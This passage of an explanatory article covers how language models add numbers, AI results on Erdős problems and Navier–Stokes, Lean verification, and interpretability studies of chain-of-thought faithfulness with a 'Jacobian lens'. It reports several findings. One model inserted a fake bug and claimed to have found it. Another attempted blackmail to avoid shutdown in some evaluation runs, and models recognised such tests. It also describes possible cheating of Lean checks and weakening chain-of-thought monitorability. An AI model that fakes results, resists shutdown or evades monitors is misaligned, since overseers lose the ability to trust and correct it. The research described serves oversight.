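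The results are least consistent for weekdays. The patching tests worked best with Monday numbered as 5, while a related test worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also studied only one model and only questions that involve counting forwards.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

A single neuron can both follow a narrow rule and form part of a wave. In questions about hours, one of the 28 neurons responds when the starting time is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5, as in six hours after 15:00. Nikankin and colleagues would probably class this as a heuristic. But the neuron also belongs to the group with period 5, whose narrow responses together make up a circle.

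The mathematics allows this too. Any rule about a last digit is a sum of waves. For instance, this expression equals 1 when the number $n$ ends in 5 and 0 when it doesn't:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-5)}{10}$$

Claude's feature for "a sum ending in 5" could be described either as a rule or as a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Part of the argument is about which description is shorter or more useful.

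The rest of the disagreement concerns facts about the models, most clearly how they represent the size of a number. A neuron that is active for answers between 150 and 180 might respond only to that range, or it might be part of a wave with period 100, in which case it should also be active between 250 and 280. The helix's straight-line component, which never repeats, carries some of the information about size. Nikankin and colleagues tested numbers up to 1,000 and counted ranges as one of their main types of rule, so they regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 neurons hurts performance most when both numbers are large.

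The studies' findings on attention also differ. In the version of GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained, attention did much of the computation of last digits. In GPT-J and the Llama models, attention mostly brings the numbers to the last token and MLPs combine them. The extra training on sums might explain this, or models might simply differ. The smaller role of waves in Gemma4-12B than in Llama3.1-8B suggests that models do differ.

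It is harder to settle whether the method is an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say it isn't, partly because it fails on some problems, whereas a true algorithm would always work. But a model that used an algorithm such as adding angles would also fail sometimes if it added them imprecisely. The 28 neurons seem too orderly to be a bag of heuristics, since the groups write in separate directions and each computes the same sum with a different period. But these neurons carry out only one step in one layer of one model, and the thousands of others that affect the answer may be much less organised.

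### Where the procedure breaks

A model could get a sum wrong because it has no rule for it, or because its rules work badly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the problems it got wrong, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Some neurons stay inactive on problems that their rules should cover, and others support the correct answer too weakly.

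The wording of a question can affect accuracy more than the numbers in it. Llama-3.1-8B answers 81% of plain questions about months correctly when the number of months is 12 or less. It gets only 19% right when asked in which month a pregnant woman will give birth, although the arithmetic is the same. Switching off the 28 neurons reduces this to 13%, so they still contribute. When Feucht and colleagues instead switched off all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy rose to 27%, which suggests that some of those neurons had been lowering it.

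In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether a model uses different neurons when a sum appears in a different form. They wrote the same calculations as plain arithmetic, as word problems and as Python code, and gave them to three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each form, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The rankings agreed most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one form.

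Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit and that the model doesn't have a separate, worse circuit for word problems.

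The experiment supports the idea of a shared circuit, but it doesn't locate the mistake. By the later layers, the successful run has started to represent the correct answer, so copying its activations may just supply that answer. The failed run might have gone wrong much earlier, for example by misreading which numbers in the word problem to combine. Copying only the representations of the two numbers, from before the model adds them, would be a better test of where the mistake occurred.

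Multiplication is a harder test for all of these accounts. The same research found that the three forms share neurons for multiplication too, but Nikankin and colleagues report that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are specific to it. The helix also fits less well. When Kantamneni and Tegmark had GPT-J multiply numbers by 1.5, patching in the helix had about 66% of the effect of patching in the whole stream, compared with 86% for addition. A general statistical summary of the same size did better, so the model must use something about the numbers that the helix leaves out.

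A rough estimate and a last digit are not enough to multiply 36 by 59. The last digit of the product, 2,124, is easy to find because 6 × 9 = 54 ends in 4. But the nearest other numbers ending in 4 are 2,114 and 2,134, so the estimate has to be within 5 of the right answer, or about 0.2%. For the sum of the same numbers, an error of 5% was acceptable. A model that multiplied this way would often get the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong.

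The answer's length causes another problem. Llama has a single token for each whole number up to 999, and the studies of addition and multiplication described here kept to answers that fit in one token. Llama needs at least two tokens to write 2,124, and it writes the leading digits first. Those digits can depend on a carry from later digits, so Llama would have to work out much of the product before writing any of it. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, split every number into single digits. These models must need some further procedure even to add 36 and 59.

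## Solving research problems in mathematics

Researchers have traced how models do simple sums, but newer and larger models work on mathematics that few adults could follow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes in *FrontierMath* that models still struggled with high-school problems in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, models were solving problems designed for top experts.

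Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test. In September 2026 the news site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* acknowledges that OpenAI paid for the creation of the test. The score is weak evidence of an ability to do research, because somebody already knew the answer to every problem.

In the First Proof project, mathematicians tested AI models under conditions closer to those of research, using ten problems they had solved in their own work but not published. In June 2026 the best model got six or seven of them basically right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

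### Open problems under fixed conditions

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so a model can't have learned it in training. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems that Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the 20th century, posed or made popular. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from 652 still open in August 2026.

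The test was a response to complaints by the mathematician Terence Tao about earlier claims. He said companies announce successes and not failures, and often don't reveal what the work cost or how much people helped. In the test, each model had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It could run code and search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but had no internet access. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

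GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved five problems in all. The computing for this cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official test.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
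|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose sums all differ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many links a network can have without a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

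Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is the easiest to state. No two different selections from the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 add up to the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 also have this property, but their largest number is 8 rather than 7. Erdős thought that in any set of $n$ numbers with this property, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra found a way to build sets whose largest number eventually falls below any given fraction of $2^n$ as $n$ grows.

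The official score leaves this one out. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's price, so the budget meter showed about half the true cost, and Astra went over $300 before it solved the problem. Astra was also working from the wrong figure for how much it had left to spend, which could have affected its other attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra used three different arguments in its six disproofs of problem 74, and three in its four proofs of problem 126. This is a first impression, but if it is right, an explanation of how Astra solved a problem on one attempt might not explain how it solved the same problem on another.

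AI could do more in 2026 than the 3% score suggests. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large release by OpenAI that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### The unit distance problem

The best-documented case is an older success on the problem of how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly $2n$. In 1946 Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, however small, a large enough set should have fewer than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs.

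In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the argument, simplified it and published a proof a few pages long. It shows that, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances.

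Erdős had used a grid and looked for a length that occurs in many directions. A step of 1 across and 8 up has length $\sqrt{65}$, because $1^2+8^2=65$. So does a step of 4 across and 7 up. In all directions, there are 16 steps of that length, and shrinking the grid makes them all one unit long. Multiplying 65 by more suitable primes gives more steps of equal length.

| Length squared | As primes | Steps of that length |
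|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |

The number of steps doubles each time, but the steps also get much longer and need a far bigger grid, so the gain is very small.

The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. Think of each point as a complex number, so that 2 across and 1 up is $2+i$. In this system the prime 5 splits into two factors, $(2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing one by the other gives a step of length exactly 1:

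$$\frac{2+i}{2-i}=\frac{3+4i}{5},\qquad \left(\tfrac35\right)^2+\left(\tfrac45\right)^2=1$$

Larger number systems also contain irrational numbers such as $\sqrt5$, and in some of them a single prime splits into many pairs of factors. Either member of each pair can go in the numerator, so $f$ pairs give $2^f$ combinations. Not all of these correspond to a number in the system, but the proof shows that enough of them do.

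The points come from a grid with $f$ complex coordinates, which the proof then flattens onto the plane without putting any two points in the same place. Suppose each extra coordinate multiplies the number of points by at most $A$ and the number of unit distances by at least $B$. With $f$ coordinates there are at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f$ unit distances, so the exponent is at least

$$\frac{\log B^f}{\log A^f}=\frac{\log B}{\log A}$$

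The $f$ cancels. If $B$ is larger than $A$, the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, however many points there are, which contradicts the conjecture. With made-up values of $A=10$ and $B=11$, the exponent would be about 1.04. Even the excess of about $6\times10^{-38}$ in the version by Alon and colleagues is enough.

The difficulty is keeping $B$ above $A$. As a number system grows, its grid usually spreads out, leaving fewer points close enough together to use. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of systems in which this spreading stays bounded.

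### What mathematicians found new in it

Most of the parts were familiar. Mathematicians already used Golod and Shafarevich's number systems to design codes, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose. The new step was to apply both to this problem while letting the number of coordinates grow.

Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explains why people could easily have missed this approach. The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to pick one larger number system and let the grid grow, as he did. Whichever system you pick, you get Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that trying a series of them would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size and found none. He had also thought of using systems of growing size, but found them intimidating to work with.

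The belief that the conjecture was true also got in the way. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to try a series of growing number systems. He guesses that this set is much shorter than the one needed for Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to one of the best mathematics journals without hesitation.

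Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample with similar effort, but nobody had a reason to bring them together. Her view is plausible but hard to test now that the answer is known, and Tsimerman warns that any finished proof can look obvious. Wood also complains that the model's paper left out references to closely related work.

Some evidence suggests that other models could also find the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of a model propose, criticise and combine ideas. It reports that the system, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, arrived at the central structure of the same proof after 15 rounds. The researchers ran it after OpenAI's result was public, so they at least knew that the problem could be solved.

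### How Lean checks a proof

Nine experts could check the unit distance proof because it was short. For longer proofs, and for hundreds of them at once, mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean. Here is a very small proof in it:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that for any natural numbers $a$ and $b$, the order of addition doesn't matter. The part after it is the proof, which here applies a theorem from Lean's library. That theorem rests on simpler ones, which in turn rest on a few basic assumptions called axioms. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. A proof of a hard theorem may have many thousands of lines, but the kernel checks it in the same way.

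For the Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom also had to guard against cheating. A model might redefine a term so that the problem becomes trivial, or insert `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept a gap in the proof. They ran each submission through a separate checker, which required the original statement to be unchanged, allowed only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecked every step with Lean's kernel.

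This is a much stricter filter than Bun's tests, because a wrong proof can pass only through a fault in the kernel, the checker or the sealed environment in which it runs. Tao said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that making AI write its proofs in such a language would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but false arguments. A mathematician can therefore be sure that a theorem is true without knowing how the model found its proof.

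Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning in Lean. In an earlier project, an AI system worked through 353 formal statements connected with Erdős's problems. One of them concerned the "density" of a set, a term with several definitions. The system settled the question under two of these definitions, but it is still open under a third.

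Lean doesn't check whether a proof credits the work it draws on. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

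A correct proof isn't necessarily comprehensible. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The proof passed Lean's checks, and Quanta Magazine reports that this gave mathematicians confidence in it. But they have struggled to learn anything from the 166-page manuscript. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the manuscript "is not written for humans", though he thinks it could help the field after some serious rewriting.

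The exact statement matters here too. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that the fluid in OpenAI's proof starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The official problem allows this, but many mathematicians are more interested in a fluid with no such force. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that two researchers claimed an AI-assisted proof of that version in November but had not released a calculation it depends on.

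### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower, because some results are partial or may be wrong.

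The claims include progress towards the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a wrong sign ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of the proof assistant Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

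Other verdicts vary widely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed it to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era and matters more than the Navier–Stokes proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't make sense of it.

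These people looked at different papers and had different concerns, so their opinions conflict less than they seem to. A result can be true, important and badly explained all at once. There is no count of how many manuscripts independent experts have read through and accepted. Until there is one, the safest results to rely on are those with a Lean proof whose formal statement a specialist has checked.

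OpenAI has said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it hasn't published the prompts. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### A recipe for a mathematician

Three ingredients of these systems are fairly well known. One is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good attempts. Mathematics suits this well because a program can often check the final answer. In a simple textbook version, which may differ from what OpenAI does, the model makes several attempts at a problem and each gets a reward $R$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If $b$ is the average reward, training changes every parameter $\theta$ like this:

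$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(R-b)\,\frac{\partial\log P(\text{attempt})}{\partial\theta}$$

Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, so $b$ is 0.25. Each right attempt then counts for +0.75 and becomes more probable, and each wrong one counts for −0.25 and becomes less probable. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so if a successful one included a lucky guess, two dead ends and a clever substitution, training makes all of them more likely. Over many problems, training should reinforce the useful habits most, but nobody specifies what they are.

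Giving models more time to think has also helped. Models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers have let these chains grow. Two researchers who trained a model for school-level olympiad problems told Scientific American in 2025 that increasing its thinking time from minutes to hours had brought surprising gains.

The last is the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

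$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can identify a correct one, which Lean can help do. Even repeated attempts can fail. Of the 63 Erdős problems that Astra didn't solve, it tried 56 between two and five times each, for a total of 172 attempts.

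OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. In 88 hours, they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

A company with enough computing power could follow this recipe and probably get a model that proves theorems. Its engineers would know how they had made the model, but not why it tried one approach and dropped another. A mechanistic explanation would have to identify the parts of the network that produced that choice.

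### From sums to proofs

Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought on the unit distance problem, says that most of it was an attempt to build a counterexample. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then reached the crucial one and worked through it methodically. At one point it wrote that number fields, the larger number systems in the proof, "deserve a closer look".

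The model's account of its search reads like a mathematician's notebook, and it may not reflect what happened inside the model. Gowers raises the possibility that much more "actual thought" lies behind each written step. Even if every sentence is accurate, the account doesn't explain why number fields seemed promising at that point.

The calculations researchers have traced inside models are far smaller. They include adding two numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, following a chain of up to four variables in a small transformer trained for that task and, more tentatively, working out (4 + 5) × 3 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each ends in a short answer, often a single token. An attribution graph covers just one token, so the Navier–Stokes work would need about 130 billion graphs, and even those would not show why the search as a whole succeeded.

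Researchers could start by studying how a model chooses a method for an easy problem. For example, there are at least two ways to prove that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. You can show that if the rule holds for one value of $n$ it holds for the next, or you can pair the first number with the last, the second with the second last, and so on. If an open model uses each method on some runs, researchers could look for a feature that is active before the model commits to one, then change that feature and see whether the model switches. They would still have to find out whether a model chooses between approaches to an open problem in a similar way.

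Work of this kind might also help with arguments over credit. Scientific American (2026) describes the ancestry of AI's mathematical ideas as famously difficult to trace. Judging by the unit distance model's chain of thought, Victor Wang thinks it probably drew on papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The model may have recalled their construction, or it may have first worked out that it needed such a construction and then remembered that one existed. The proof would look the same either way, and only OpenAI has the parameters that might show which happened.

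## Asking a model how it reached its answer

Models readily explain in clear English how they solved a problem, but their explanations may not match the computation they performed. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1 from the ones column to the tens. The attribution graph for the sum shows no carrying, only the two paths for the rough size and the last digit. The graph is incomplete and may omit a carrying step, but those paths can produce 95 without one.

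The model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, so it probably isn't hiding anything when its explanation doesn't match its method. Training improved its addition by making correct totals more probable, whatever method produced them. It learned to explain addition by predicting text that contains many descriptions of carrying, so it gives one when asked how a sum was done, whether it or someone else did the sum. Ordinary training doesn't compare the explanation with the method.

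A model can also argue for a choice it didn't make. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. When it had a clear preference, they began its answer with the other option and let it continue. It argued for the inserted option in 88% of cases. Those arguments can't explain why the answer began that way, because the researchers wrote the beginning. But when they inserted a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for somebody else, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

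People also give false accounts of themselves. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache compare the model's account of how it adds with cases such as choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they didn't make.

### Working written before the answer

Claude described its addition after it had answered 95, so the description did not help produce the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use what it has written as it continues, and it does this at length when working on programs and proofs.

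A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. An answer can depend on a chain of thought that leaves out some of the answer's causes. Suppose a model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by writing 21, then 42, then 49. If you change the 42 to 52 and the model finishes with 59, the answer depends on the text. But the text doesn't show how the model got 21 from 4 + 17, and it may omit an outside influence, such as a remark by the user that the answer ought to be 49.

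There is good reason to expect a model's answer to depend partly on the reasoning it writes down. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start again at the first layer with that result available. Neel Nanda makes this point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of replies that Anthropic invited. He thinks reading chains of thought is an extremely useful way to monitor current models, but he doesn't expect it to work forever, because larger models can do more steps without writing anything down. OpenAI reports lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which means its reasoning is harder to check for signs of misbehaviour.

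Gurnee and colleagues indirectly tested whether a model relies on the steps it writes out. They suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations while it worked on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Its score fell much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. The written steps apparently held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its internal state. This is good evidence that the text was useful to the model, but it doesn't show whether the text was a complete account of how the model reached its answers.

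Another of their experiments tested whether a reason the model wrote down actually caused its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. In 71% of them, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

The team then ablated the internal directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test therefore seems to have been one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one. The model still declined in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

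Nanda raises a simpler explanation. The ablation may just stop the model from writing that the situation is a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the ordinary runs that didn't mention a test contained no blackmail either. At the rate seen after the ablation, about four of those roughly 52 runs would have included an attempt, so finding none is modest evidence for his view.

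### The Jacobian lens

The team found the directions for words like "fake" with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. It takes the model's internal state at one layer and lists the words that this state disposes the model to write, either immediately or later in the text. To build it, they measured how small changes in the state alter later outputs:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

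Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at position $t'$, which is the same as $t$ or later. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in the final stream changes when you slightly change each number in the earlier stream. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and over 1,000 prompts similar to the training text, so $J_\ell$ is a single table for each layer.

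To read a particular state $h_\ell$, researchers multiply it by this table and treat the result as if it had come from the last layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function norm rescales the numbers. $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning the final stream into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities make up the readout.

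The average matters because a change can have an unusual effect in one context. A direction in the stream might raise the score of "spider" by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 in three texts. Its average effect is 0.4, so the lens would associate it with "spider". Another direction might raise the score by 0.9 in a riddle about webs but lower it by 0.5 and 0.4 in two other texts. Its average effect is zero, so the lens would not associate it with the word.

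An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly to a middle layer. This works well near the end of the model but less well earlier, where the model represents the same words differently.

The lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at every layer, so researchers can also use it to replace one word with another inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the states that can be built by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

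### Words that don't appear in the text

Anthropic's plain-language research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude reads code with an unmentioned bug, the lens shows "ERROR". A model that checks code, as copies of Claude did during the port of Bun, could use this signal before anyone asks about the bug. The word alone doesn't show how the model noticed the bug.

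The lens can also show intermediate results that a model never writes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and had it answer directly. Across the layers, 21 reached the top of the readout, then 42, then 49. In patching experiments, these results affected the answer at the same depths.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed a similar hidden step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

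Replacing the animal took effect earlier than replacing the number, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it found the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both replacements should have started to work at the same depth.

The team also found some evidence of planning in verse. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the team replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, much as in the rabbit couplet, though this is only one example.

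Sometimes the readout conflicts with what the model writes. In the experiment with inserted preferences, "BUT" appeared strongly just after the option the model had previously rejected, although the model usually went on to defend that option. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The readout included "panic" at the moment of the change and "fake" as the model wrote that it would add the bug. Someone reading only the model's writing would have missed the "panic", and perhaps the "fake" too.

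To find out what depends on such representations, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest at every token position across a band of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not suppress representations of words the model was about to write. The model remained fluent and could still classify the sentiment of a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the test. Its summaries and sonnets scored worse than those of the unaltered Claude Haiku 4.5.

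### What the model uses without being able to report it

A model can use a fact in one way that goes through the J-space and in another that doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and, as the model read the question, replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
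| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The model kept writing in Spanish but answered direct questions as if the passage were in French. It must have had other information about the language that the replacement didn't change. The team got much the same result with eight passages.

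Claude can use the length of a line without being able to report it from the J-space at that moment, then make it available when somebody asks. To continue text with lines of a regular width, it has to keep track of how long each line is. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't change where it ended the line. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

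The J-space explains less than 10% of the variation in the model's residual stream at any layer, and typically held only 6% to 7% of the representation of an individual concept. Yet when researchers tried to change which item the model named, changing that small part brought the new item into the model's five most probable answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for changing the rest. The part of a representation that lets a model report a concept is therefore much smaller than the whole.

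### Limits of the lens

The lens can only list single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. Even a clear list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or something they have failed to recognise.

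Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. The model may not yet have formed anything it could report, or the lens may be unable to read what is there. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, or how to predict which tasks will need it. They think the lens will be useful for finding misbehaviour, but don't claim it catches everything. A well-practised harmful habit might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does.

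Nanda works for a competitor, so his attempt to repeat the findings is a useful check. He and two colleagues built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts. They reproduced several results, including a weak effect on which item the model named when asked. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because they made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable than Claude. On questions with a hidden step, replacing the final answer worked better than replacing the intermediate one, so that test didn't show the two-step process found in Claude.

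Nanda is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens can partly read it. He expects false alarms and omissions, and would use the lens to suggest explanations rather than confirm them. He also distinguishes finding the variables in a computation, which the lens does, from finding its algorithm. The lens can show that 21 appeared after 4 + 17, but not how the model added the numbers.

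### The comparison with the human brain

Gurnee and colleagues borrowed their interpretation from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in separate unconscious systems, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of those systems can use. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, call the discovery of the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research". They see strong parallels in its limited capacity, its use in flexible reasoning and the way many parts of the model draw on it. (They acknowledge using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with their first draft.)

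They also describe important differences. Information enters the human workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way called ignition, and they think researchers have yet to demonstrate this fully in Claude. After they raised the issue, the Anthropic team gave the model inputs that blended two country names. The early layers reflected the mixture, but a little over a third of the way through the model, the internal state tended to settle on one country. This resembles ignition, but it doesn't show that different contents compete for entry as they do in people.

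The J-space can hold about 25 active word directions, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. But many of those words overlap in meaning, and when Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time. The brain can sustain activity through loops, while information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so Dehaene and Naccache advise caution about comparing it with a human mind.

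Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues are less certain that there is a single workspace. In their invited commentary, they accept that some representations are unusually available for reasoning and report, but suggest that many separate mechanisms might make them available. The lens selects directions that influence later output, so it isn't surprising if they also influence a lot else inside the model. The paper offers some evidence of shared machinery, including a small group of attention heads that pass J-space contents between positions, but Butlin and his colleagues want more evidence.

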